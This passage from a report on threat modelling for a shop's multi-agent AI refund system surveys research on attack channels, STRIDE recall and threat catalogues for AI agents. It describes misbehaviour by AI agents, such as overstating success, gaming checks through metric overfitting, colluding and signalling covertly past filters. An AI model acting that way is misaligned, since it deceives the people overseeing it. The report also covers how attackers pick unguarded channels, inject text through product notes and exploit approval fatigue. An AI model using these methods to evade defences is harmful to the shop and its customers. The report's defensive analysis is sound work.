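An attacker can use the same ranking to choose targets. When Li and colleagues corrupted two channels at once, attacks succeeded 48% of the time on the two highest-scoring channels, 35% on two random ones and about 26% on the two lowest-scoring ones.

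In further tests, a defender guarded two channels while an attacker corrupted three. An attacker who knew the channel ranking but not the defence attacked the top three channels, two of which were guarded, and succeeded only 7–20% of the time. An attacker who also knew which channels were guarded chose the next three and succeeded up to 97% of the time. These tests probably assume that a guard blocks everything, since the real detector stopped far fewer attacks.

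Choosing the guarded channels at random before each run helped somewhat against an attacker who knew about the defence. In the chain, ring and hub, always guarding the top two channels held the less informed attacker to a 9.2% success rate, but the attacker who knew about the defence succeeded 58.3% of the time. Picking two of the top four at random raised the first rate to 12.8% and lowered the second to 47.8%. The shop should therefore keep its ranking confidential. The topology may need protection too, because *Illusion* (2026) warns that an attacker who learns it can target critical agents.

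### Channels and outcomes the ranking leaves out

The score covers only messages between agents, so it doesn't rank the shop's customer chat, product notes, case record or refund interface. The analyst could adapt the clean-run test to these channels, for example by switching off the case record and counting how many decisions change. The score also needs channels that persist from one run to the next, so it doesn't suit temporary agents.

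Li and colleagues tested only attacks on integrity, in which false information leads to a wrong result, so their ranking could be misleading for disclosure. Suppose the database agent sends the supervisor a customer's address along with every order date. Removing the address would change no refund decision, so a test based on decisions would rate the address as unimportant.

Studies of disclosure suggest a different order. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent private details and had another try to extract them over ten rounds. With six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25% of the details in a full mesh and 13% in a chain, the reverse of the order that Li and colleagues found for false information. In the chain, the attacker recovered 22% from a neighbour but only 1% from the far end. GPT-4o leaked about 5% or less in every topology, with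 no consistent order, so the choice of model can matter more than the layout.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios in six layouts. Some unauthorised disclosure occurred in 61–63% of scenarios whatever the layout, but the layout changed who received the information. In 34–39% of seven-agent scenarios with a hub, and 50–52% with a hierarchy, private details reached an agent that wasn't in the original two-agent version. Leakage varied even more between frameworks, by a factor of about 150.

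Interruption may also need its own ranking of channels. In the system with two routes, Zhou and colleagues found that 3% of programming tasks failed with false content and all of them failed with missing content. But in online shopping tasks, nearly 100% failed with false content and 53% with missing content.

The shop should therefore rank its channels separately for each outcome. For disclosure, it could start with the channels that carry customers' details to agents that don't need them. The rankings may conflict. Giving a second agent the full order file to check the supervisor's refund decisions would make a false report easier to catch, but it would also add another agent that could leak the customer's address.

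## What do analysts and published threat lists miss?

A ranking of channels helps only with threats that someone has already thought of. To count the threats that people miss, researchers would need a complete list to compare against, and nobody has one for a real system. Studies therefore use substitutes, such as a catalogue, another team's findings or deliberately planted flaws.

### STRIDE's six categories

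Most of the measurements concern STRIDE, a method from Microsoft named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024), in *I’m Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, match each kind to the security property it violates:

| Category | Property violated | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief logs in as the staff operator |
| Tampering | Integrity | The thief marks a kettle as returned |
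| Repudiation | Non-repudiation, or proof of who acted | An agent approves a refund, and nobody can show which one |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The chat reveals another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone floods the chat with messages |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Text in the product notes leads to a refund |

Tampering includes destroying data, so it covers both modification and loss. Disclosure is also one of the shop's outcomes, and denial of service matches interruption. Spoofing and elevation of privilege are mostly ways of gaining access, which the shop's analyst handles with the access table and the indirect test.

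An analyst using STRIDE starts with a data flow diagram, which has four types of element: external entities (people and systems outside the software), processes, data stores and data flows. In the "per element" version, a chart shows which of the six threat categories apply to each type. Spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows. All six apply to processes. The analyst would therefore consider two kinds of threat for the shop's customer, three for the case record and six for each agent.

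In the "per interaction" version, the analyst considers connected elements together, such as the supplier and the policy agent it sends notes to. Microsoft's free threat modelling tool works this way, while OWASP Threat Dragon, also free, examines each element separately.

The kettle threat is easy to miss with the chart. The supplier is an external entity, but it isn't impersonating anyone or denying anything. The notes are a data flow, but nobody alters them on the way. The threat fits best under elevation of privilege at the policy agent, and when the analyst gets there, they may no longer be thinking about the supplier. The per-interaction version might help because it considers the supplier and the policy agent together.

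### How much students overlooked

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested the per-element version of the technique on 57 final-year master's students at KU Leuven. Teams of three to five analysed an online publishing system for newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation and the method's catalogue of example threats, arranged in 12 trees. Teams in the study's first two years averaged about 25 person-hours each.

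The researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports. In the third year, the system also had controls on who could log in and what they could do.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students and teams | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
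| Applicable threats that teams found (recall) | 36% | 31% |

The students missed 64% of the applicable threats in the first two years and 69% in the third. An average team in the first two years reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. The rate of 1.8 threats an hour falls to 0.9 when the time spent writing them up is included.

Teams varied widely. One found 53 threats and missed 2, although it also reported the most incorrect ones, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The teams did not repeatedly miss any particular threat, but denial of service had the most omissions, almost three times as many as correct findings. Scandariato and Wuyts, who marked the reports, had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed the teams.

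The students also didn't realise how much they had missed. Most rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more. An analyst's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a threat list is nearly complete.

These figures measure recall against the catalogue, which the students were free to consult. A reported threat counted as correct only if it matched something in the catalogue, so a team that discovered a new kind of threat would have got no credit. The study shows how much people miss even when they can consult a catalogue, but not how many real threats the catalogue leaves out.

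The scoring was lenient about repetition. If a team described eavesdropping on one data flow, it didn't have to repeat the threat for the others. If the teams had covered every element separately, they would have faced an average of 214 threats. At the measured pace, one analyst would have needed up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

A later experiment did not settle whether analysing a system interaction by interaction would reduce the omissions. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students, mostly in pairs, analyse a home monitoring system. Only 40% of the threats reported by the per-element teams and 43% of those reported by the per-interaction teams were correct. Mbaka and Tuma did not count missed threats, so they did not measure recall. The original experiment had found a significant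 difference in recall between the two variants, and that finding still needs checking.

The drop from 81% correct to about 40% is partly due to how Mbaka and Tuma marked the entries. Some pairs listed categories without explaining how the threat could happen, and they marked these entries as wrong. One pair had 7 correct entries and 63 incorrect ones.

### Do professionals do better?

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed two teams of car-industry experts, who each had six hours to analyse a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. One team of three used per-element STRIDE and ranked the threats afterwards. The other team, three experts and a trainee, used a variant of STRIDE in which they first decided which assets mattered most, then concentrated on threats to those.

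| | Standard STRIDE | Important assets first | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |

The standard team missed half of the known high-priority threats, even though it finished about an hour early. At some of the places where the other team found a threat, the standard team had noted conclusions such as "Repudiation is not a problem." Together the teams found 19 different threats, and neither found more than 13 of them. The real total could be higher, because a threat that both teams missed would not appear in the study.

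Neither team reported a threat that was definitely wrong. But the standard team listed another 15 that were too vague to judge, including one with little detail beyond the fact that the phone could be hacked. The team that started with important assets wrote more detailed scenarios. Only one team used each method, so the difference could be due to the people rather than the method.

Professionals would probably make fewer errors than the students, since the experts made few clear mistakes. The students' tendency to overlook threats seems more likely to hold for professionals, although the 64–69% figure is specific to one system and one catalogue. Scandariato and colleagues cite studies in which students did about as well as professionals, but at other tasks, such as choosing software requirements. The students were also reasonably well prepared by industry standards. They had several lectures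 and a supervised lab session, while most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of training in threat modelling.

### Can software fill the gaps?

Conventional tools apply fixed rules to a diagram, so they don't skip elements as a tired analyst might. But their output can be too general to use. Jawad and colleagues interviewed 15 people, mostly software engineers and security experts, about reports that Microsoft's tool and Threat Dragon had generated for a vaccination records system. The participants wanted specific threats and remedies, and the reports did not give them enough to make decisions confidently. Some Threat Dragon entries had descriptions such as "A generic tampering threat".

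Language models can write more specific threats, and researchers have begun to test how many they find. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) gave a model the components, data flows and trust boundaries of a system from OWASP's Threat Model Library, but withheld the system's 11 published threats. The model produced 12 threats, which covered 5 of the published ones fully and the other 6 partly.

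The recall is 45% or 100%, depending on how one counts partial matches. Many of the partial matches differed in level of detail. For example, the hidden list had one entry for an attacker taking over the part that manages the system, whereas the model separately listed tampering with audit logs, compromise of the login service and other threats. The test covered a single system from a published library, so the model may have seen the answers in training.

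*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on two programs with known flaws, which their makers had built in for people to practise on. The team compared Microsoft's tool with their own, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5 and a library of published threat lists. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws. For each flaw, an expert then judged whether any reported threat described it or the condition behind it.

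| | Cloud application (7 flaws) | Banking application (63 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, without extra project documents | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, two configurations with extra documents combined | – | 58 |

At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. The largest difference, which matters directly to the shop, was in the banking application's AI support agent. Microsoft's tool missed all 10 of the agent's known flaws, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations found them all. Microsoft's tool did well on ordinary problems, such as how the program manages logged-in sessions.

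The two configurations that used extra documents found 54 and 52 flaws separately, and each caught some that the other missed. An analyst who uses a language model should therefore run it more than once and vary the information it gets.

The 93% should be treated with some caution. Adamov and colleagues built one of the tools, and they did not penalise threats that matched no flaw, so a tool that listed everything imaginable could have scored 100%. The flaws are also public, and although the researchers renamed both programs, GPT-5 may still have recognised them. Current models are well ahead of GPT-5 and would probably find more. But people plant flaws in practice programs to teach well-known lessons, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a tool can find unfamiliar threats.

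This 93% is not comparable with the students' 36%, because the students had to find general kinds of threat in a catalogue, while the tool had to describe particular flaws in a program.

Tests of other systems have mainly measured the quality of what they write. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) used a team of agents to read the source code of seven applications and produce about 12 threats for each. A panel of language models scored the threats, attack trees and remedies between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. These scores don't measure what share of the real threats the agents found, though the system pauses to let a human expert add missing ones.

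Analysts can still miss threats when they use a method designed for AI. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to one company's software, which turns customers' emails into market reports. The methods found different threats and gave little help with risks from suppliers' software or from the people who use the system.

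### Catalogues for AI agents

Analysts who use published catalogues don't have to think of every threat themselves. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies the foundation's general list of agent threats to multi-agent systems. The guide is still at version 1.0, although OWASP released a second version of a related guide, *Securing Agentic Applications*, in November 2026.

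OWASP's guide uses MAESTRO, the framework behind the worked example with eight threats mentioned earlier. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each:

| Layer | Example of a threat |
|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | False reviews promote a malicious agent |
| 6. Security and compliance | An attacker evades an AI system that looks for attacks |
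| 5. Evaluation and observability | Private data leaks through logs |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker uses the agents' computers to mine cryptocurrency |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A software library contains malicious code |
| 2. Data operations | Someone plants false material among the documents that agents retrieve |
| 1. Foundation models | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |

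MAESTRO lists about 50 threats across its seven layers, and a further list covers attacks that pass from one layer to another. *Overview*, the introduction to a playbook based on OWASP's guide, presents MAESTRO as a complement to OWASP's threat list.

Huang criticises STRIDE for having no categories for attacks on machine learning and for not explicitly considering how agents affect one another. Huang also considers OCTAVE too general to capture the weaknesses of AI agents, and faults older methods for neglecting collusion. Yet none of MAESTRO's own layers has an entry for collusion, so an analyst who relied on the layers alone could easily leave it out.

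Microsoft's catalogue shows how quickly such lists age. The first version, from April 2025, drew mainly on interviews, threat modelling across companies and early experience. Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack systems in order to find their weaknesses, then spent a year testing agents in real use. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories:

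| New category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plug-in or tool description from outside contains instructions that change an agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinator believes it |
| Visual attack | An agent that operates a screen obeys text that people can't see |
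| Session contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases later steps |
| Plug-in and protocol abuse | A malicious tool server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones |
| Capability disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for asking a human |

Some of these reflect new technology more than oversight, since agents that operate screens only recently came into everyday use. But Microsoft also reports that the tests contradicted some of its earlier predictions and uncovered failures it had not expected.

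The red team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. People grew tired of approving requests, or approved a series of small steps that were harmless one by one but harmful together. In several tests, text from outside led to serious results, such as stolen data, even though no one had done more than start the agent. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on learning how the system worked, and often the testers only had to ask it. Microsoft describes the frequencies in words such as "very high" and gives no counts, so the findings don't show how much more common one failure is than another.

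### What OWASP's guide left out

In August 2025, four months after OWASP's guide appeared, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, compared it with research on multi-agent security. They found ten categories that it did not cover:

| Missing category | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning collapse | A planning agent gives vague subgoals, and another agent attempts impossible actions |
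| Metric overfitting | Agents insert keywords to pass an automatic test without doing the task |
| Unsafe delegation escalation | A checking agent inherits permission to carry out tasks |
| Evaluation failures | Vague success criteria let a checker accept invented answers |
| Delegation pressure | A planning agent forces a task through despite a checker's objections |
| Persuasive framing | Confident wording leads a checker to approve faulty work |
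| Covert coordination | Two agents develop a private signal that gets past a filter |
| Attacks split between agents | Each of several agents does a permitted part of a forbidden task |
| Distortion by security monitoring | A filter removes context, and the answer becomes wrong |
| Context confusion | An agent mixes up messages from agents in different roles |

They considered another seven only partly covered:

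- goals that drift as agents pass a task along
- invented facts that spread between agents
- agents that approve each other's work for mutual benefit
- legitimate agents that overstate their success
- hidden functions in a model that let copies of it coordinate
- agents whose conflicting goals lead them to attack one another
- AI-generated messages that manipulate the people who maintain software

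Some of these need further work before they belong on a security list. Reasoning collapse, for instance, may only mean that a system performs poorly. In the shop, it would count as a threat if vague instructions led the transaction agent to pay the wrong refund. The categories also overlap. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt note that invented facts can set off both reasoning collapse and goal drift. Their comparison identifies gaps in the guide but doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

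The entry on security monitoring is particularly useful because it covers harm caused by a defence. One remedy on the shop's list was a filter that removes any field from the database agent's messages that the supervisor didn't request. If it removed a note that a kettle had been recalled as dangerous, the supervisor might refuse a refund the customer was owed. The analyst would find this threat only by listing the filter as part of the system, with its own access.

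### Should the shop use a catalogue or a grid?

A catalogue draws on real attacks, and it would add at least two channels that the shop's grid is missing. The grid has no channel for human approval, so it contains no threat in which the staff operator tires of approving requests. It also has no channel for the agents' standing instructions, so no cell covers a customer who asks the chat which tools it can use and gets a full answer. Each missing channel leaves out 36 combinations (nine principals times four outcomes), which an analyst can't find by checking the remaining cells more carefully.

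An analyst can use a grid to find threats that no one has yet seen. For the cell "supplier, customer chat, interruption", the analyst considers how a kettle supplier could interrupt the shop's customer chat. The supplier might publish product notes so long that the policy agent spends minutes on every case while customers wait. The catalogues above weren't written for this shop, so they could at most offer a general entry such as denial of service. A catalogue also can't include an attack until somebody has noticed or imagined it, and Microsoft took more than a year to publish its additions.

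Using a catalogue or a grid still takes thought. The students in Leuven had a catalogue but overlooked about two-thirds of the threats in it. Software can mark the 307 possible cells in the grid, but a person or a language model has to turn each one into a plausible event, and a person might tire of that as the students did.

The shop would do best to read a catalogue first, use it to find missing channels and assets, and then build the grid. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and advises readers to consider whether each failure can occur in their system, and under what conditions. The shop would get most of the answers from the access table and the indirect test.

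### Attacks that researchers have hardly studied

Threat catalogues depend on research as well as experience, and the research is uneven. Yang and colleagues reviewed 197 works and identified eight recurring paths by which attacks move through a multi-agent system. The table counts the works they list as representative evidence for each path, and some works appear in more than one row.

| Attack path | Main evidence | Emerging evidence |
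|---|---|---|
| Harmful content enters, or harmless pieces combine | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful influence spreads or persists | 11 | 8 |
| An attacker changes routes or roles | 7 | 7 |
| Agents collude or sway a group decision | 13 | 10 |
| Other agents or stored information redirect an agent's goal | 4, none fully direct | 3 |
| Protected information leaks between principals | 11 | 4 |
| Delegation carries authority too far | 10 | 9 |
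| Interference with shared resources or controls disrupts the service | 1 | 2 |

There is little research on redirected goals, partly because it is hard to prove that an agent's goals have changed. Many experiments show that agents can persuade one another, but an agent that changes its answer once may return to normal in the next case. Researchers have to show that other agents or stored information caused a lasting change. For the shop, they would have to show that the supervisor still favours generous refunds after other agents have stopped pressing for them.

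The one main work on shared resources is CORBA, an attack in which blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent. Yang and colleagues also found little evidence on attackers who disable the components that control a system. Attackers can target defences too. Overloading a monitor, for example, may stop both the monitoring and any work awaiting its approval.

Few studies cover interruption, but such attacks aren't necessarily difficult. In Malla and Siby's tests, an attacker who controlled only web pages could usually keep teams of agents from finishing their work. Interruption makes up 100 of the 307 cells in the shop's grid, so the shop has little research to draw on for almost a third of its possible threats.

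The better-studied paths also have gaps. Yang and colleagues found limited controlled evidence on one principal stealing another's tool instructions, although Microsoft's red team found that learning such details made many of its most damaging attacks possible. Most studies of routes and roles keep both fixed during a run, while real systems may add agents or reassign their work. Researchers have studied how harmful influence spreads much more than how to remove it. If the supplier's false rule had reached the case record and all five agents, the shop would find few papers on how to confirm that it was gone.

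## Can a list of threats be proved complete, and what should be done if it cannot?

An analyst who has read the catalogues and filled in the grid may want to tell the shop's managers that the list is complete. That could mean any of three things:

- The analyst has considered every cell of the grid.
- The analyst has considered every threat in a particular database.
- The list contains every threat the shop really faces.

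To check the claim about the grid, a reviewer can count the cells and confirm that all 432 have an answer and a reason. The reviewer can also repeat the direct and indirect tests. But the analyst may have considered a combination and marked its cell without thinking of the right event.

A reviewer can also check the claim about a database. In *Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees*, Paul (2014) proposed a way for software to draft attack trees for large systems while engineers are still designing them. In Paul's example, the root of the tree is a loss of integrity in the manual braking of a car used as a taxi. The software adds branches for the states the car can be in, the types of asset involved, the points where an attack could enter, the threats at each point and the sources of those threats. It takes the threats from the knowledge base of EBIOS, a French risk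 assessment method, which lists six threats to people. Two of them, influencing a person and overloading a person, affect integrity, so the software attaches both to the driver.

Because the software goes through the whole knowledge base, Paul can claim completeness "with respect to that database", and anyone with a copy can confirm it. In the conclusion, Paul drops the qualification and claims the method gives a complete analysis of threats and vulnerabilities. That claim is too strong, since Paul also acknowledges that the method misses attacks during development, such as the theft of design documents. A design also shows how engineers expect people to use a system, not everything people could do. The taxi's design gives the passenger no reason to touch the brake pedal, but it can't rule out that a passenger knows where the pedal is.

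Nobody can check the claim about real threats in the same way. No amount of searching can confirm it, because a single undiscovered threat would make it false. The shop's grid had an answer in every cell and still left out approval requests and the agents' standing instructions.

### A question that no algorithm can always answer

One part of the problem, how permissions spread, has an exact mathematical result. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every access-control system, whether a right could ever reach someone who should not have it.

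Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object. Subjects count as objects too, so a subject can hold rights over another subject or itself. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a list of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might check that Sam owns a file, then add "read" to Joe's cell for that file. The table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would put that right into a cell that didn't contain it.

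The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer. It uses Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following fixed rules. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues turn a machine into a table as follows:

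1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a square becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which only the subject for the square being read holds.
4. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. If the rule is "in state *q*, on reading X, write Y, move right and enter state *p*", the command checks for *q* and X, deletes them, adds Y in the same cell and gives *p* to the next subject.
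5. If the machine reaches the end of the squares used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that represents the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide whether a table is safe could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Restricting the commands can help. If each command may carry out only one step, an algorithm exists. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the 1976 proof about how hard that case can be (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*). If commands can't create anything, the table can take only a limited number of forms, so a computer could in principle try them all. But no known method is fast for every large table of this kind.

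### A model with a fast answer

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, complained that attackers often broke supposedly secure systems within hours, and that designers relied on informal arguments instead of proof. Their work belongs to the take-grant model, which Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes as a graph. An arrow from one node to another shows which rights the first holds over the second. Subjects can change the graph in only four ways:

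- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over a node can copy that node's rights.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it copies of its own rights.
- **Create:** a subject can create a node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

Rights can also travel against the direction of an arrow. Suppose the shop's supervisor has the "take" right over the policy agent. It can copy the policy agent's rights, but if the two cooperate, the policy agent can also get the supervisor's permission to order refunds:

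1. The policy agent creates a folder and holds "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The supervisor takes the "grant" right over the folder from the policy agent.
3. The supervisor grants the folder its permission to order refunds.
4. The policy agent takes that permission from the folder.

Among cooperating subjects, the direction of a "take" or "grant" arrow doesn't matter, so an algorithm mainly has to find which subjects are connected. Paths that run through passive objects must meet a few extra conditions. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of nodes.

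Under the four rules, designers can no longer write their own commands, so the shop couldn't express "the transaction agent receives this permission only after the supervisor and the operator both approve". Bishop also describes cases between the two models. If commands can never delete anything, the general question remains undecidable when a command may check for two rights, but becomes decidable when it may check for only one.

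Another decidable family of systems limits how subjects create other subjects. A new subject can never have more rights than its parent, and two different types of subject can't each create the other, even through descendants. The shop could apply both restrictions to temporary agents. A helper would start with no permission that the supervisor lacks, and no helper could create a supervisor. These restrictions alone wouldn't make every question about the shop decidable, because its other rules for passing on permissions would also have to fit the model.

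### What the proof means for a fixed system of agents

Despite the 1976 result, the shop's analyst can work out who can reach the refund interface. If the shop's permissions stay fixed, the indirect test finishes after a few passes. Harrison and colleagues point out that algorithms may still exist for particular systems, or even whole classes of them. Their proof does rule out a universal checker for agents that can create other agents and pass on permissions under any rules their designers choose. A reliable tool therefore has to restrict the systems it accepts or sometimes fail to give a definite answer.

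Even where an algorithm exists, people have to decide whom to trust. A file's owner can always give away rights to it, so almost every system would fail a safety test that included the owner. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing reliable subjects from the table before running the test. If the shop trusts the staff operator and removes them from the table, the result doesn't cover a dishonest operator or a thief with the operator's password.

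A result about the access table may also not hold for the software. Bishop calls a model "safe" if the unwanted transfer can't happen in it, and a real system "secure" only if its model is safe and the programmers implemented it correctly. For example, a mistake in the chat software could expose an address that the shop's access table protects.

The theorem covers only a small part of the problem. It does not apply to the kettle threat, for example, because the supplier never gains a right to anything. Even an analyst who could answer every question about rights would still have no proof that the list of threats was complete, mainly because any description of a system leaves things out.

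### When the description is wrong

Analysts leave out many threats on purpose, because they assume something that makes the threats impossible. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one document-delivery service, 91 written by master's students and five by experts. Of the students' assumptions, 58% excluded threats, as did 74% of the experts'. The students stated how an assumption affected the list of threats in only about 30% of cases. One student wrote only "passwords are encrypted", so a later reader has to work out which threats the student dropped.

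Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions implausible, and 23 of the 91 students had made at least one of these. One student assumed that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although they show who has received or read a document. Of the experts' 38 assumptions, one was judged implausible. The researchers counted only clear errors, so other assumptions could have been wrong. A small error rate still matters, because one false assumption can hide a whole group of threats.

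Parts that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. Suppose one computer holds top-secret and secret files, and another holds secret and public files. Each has controls strong enough to separate neighbouring levels. If the owner linked them, an attacker who broke both sets of controls could make a top-secret file public. A single computer holding both top-secret and public files would have needed much stronger controls. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) presents an algorithm for finding such paths. For a fixed number of secrecy levels, its running time grows in proportion to the number of computers and links. An analyst can use it to check for such combinations, as long as every computer has a correct rating.

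Agents make combinations harder to predict. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes security standards for agents from different organisations, argues that agents assemble workflows while running, so nobody can calculate in advance what permissions each workflow will need. It also cites research showing that security properties of separate agent protocols can fail when a system combines the protocols. For example, the shop's extra agent for reporting faults and the database agent might each pass a separate review, yet together they could leak an address to the supplier.

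For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven large organisations in 2022 and 2023. The practitioners generally had no strict criteria for when an analysis was finished. Sessions usually ended when nobody suggested new threats or the group had covered every element. But a team can run out of ideas well before it has found all the threats. A correct list can also go out of date, especially if agents can create others during a run. The organisations rarely revisited their threat models, and none had software that triggered a new analysis after a change.

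The effort of starting again may be one reason. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) examined 20 commercial projects, and the threat modelling experts spent an average of 69 hours on each project. When a system changed, repeating the whole process was often the only practical way to update the analysis.

### Keeping track of what the list leaves out

A team can save much of that work by recording which threats each assumption excludes. In the shop's grid, the indirect test ruled out 125 cells, and all of them depend on three assumptions:

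| Assumption | Cells it rules out | Change that should reopen them |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can delete a message, a chat or a refund order after sending it | 90 | New chat or payment software, or a setting that deletes old messages |
| Only the supplier can change, block or delete the product notes | 24 | An agent gets permission to edit the notes |
| The supplier can't read anything the agents write | 11 | An agent starts to send the supplier reports |

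The shop should test the assumption about deletion first, because it rules out 90 cells. If the payment software turned out to have a delete button, the analyst could go straight to the affected cells. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording each assumption and its effect on the list for this reason. Yskout and colleagues add that someone should check whether important assumptions hold. The assumption about what the supplier can read is already doubtful if the notes feed shows when an agent last fetched the notes.

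The shop also needs to record the scope of its list. The list covers the running system, for example, but not the theft of the agents' code during development. A manager who reads "no threats from former developers" should be able to see whether the analyst ruled such threats out or never looked for them.

An "other" row gives the team somewhere to put events that fit none of the existing categories. If the shop added "other" to its actors, channels and outcomes, the grid would have 10 × 13 × 5 = 650 cells, and every possible threat would belong somewhere. The grid would be complete only by definition, because nobody can work through "other actor, other channel, other outcome" as they can a named cell. The row is useful if someone is responsible for it and regularly adds incidents, near misses and staff concerns. Similarly, when a source of threats doesn't appear in the design, Paul's method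 keeps it in the attack tree as a branch for an expert to develop or close.

Some events should automatically trigger a new analysis. For the shop, these include a new agent, tool, supplier or permission, a changed model, rewritten agent instructions, and any incident missing from the list. An ordinary program could compare the real permissions with the access table every night. A practitioner interviewed by Verreydt and colleagues worried that automation could open ten thousand tickets at once. The shop could avoid this by reopening only the cells that depend on the changed assumption, then rerunning the indirect test.

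### Estimating what two teams both missed

Two teams that work separately will probably find more than one, and the overlap between their results gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists count fish this way. They catch and mark 100 fish, return them to the lake and make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the 100 marked fish were probably about half the population, so the lake holds about 200. This method is called capture–recapture. If the two catches contain *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> fish and *m* of them are in both, the estimated total is:

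*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) contains suitable figures for this estimate, but not the estimate itself. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Each spent eight hours on an identical copy of one network. Twenty could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, while the other twenty, matched by experience, could not use any language model. The researchers accepted a finding only if the tester had evidence for it.

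The assisted group made 104 distinct findings and the unassisted group made 62, with 46 in common. The estimated total is 104 × 62 / 46 ≈ 140. Between them, the groups made 104 + 62 − 46 = 120 distinct findings, so by that estimate both missed about 20. Yu and colleagues also ran an AI agent alone on the same network, and it made eight findings that neither group had, which confirms that the groups missed some.

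The formula assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more or less likely than any other flaw to be found by the second team. That usually isn't true, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. Each team finds about 50 flaws, and about 41 of them are the same. The formula then estimates a total of about 61, although the system has 100.

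In this study, every tester started from the same entry point, and some of the flaws lay in internal networks behind it. Only 3 of the 20 unassisted testers and 13 of the 20 assisted ones found any flaws there. If those flaws were hard for both groups to find, the estimate is too low. But the groups also took different routes. Of the 13 assisted testers who got inside, 12 entered through the same application, while two unassisted testers entered through a gateway that no assisted tester broke. Such differences reduce the overlap between the groups' findings, which raises the estimate. The figure of 140 is probably too low overall, but the group totals aren't enough to confirm this.

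It is also an estimate of vulnerabilities, not threats. A weak password might be one finding, but a thief, a former employee and a curious colleague could each exploit it. A penetration test of this kind would not report a power cut or a supplier who lies.

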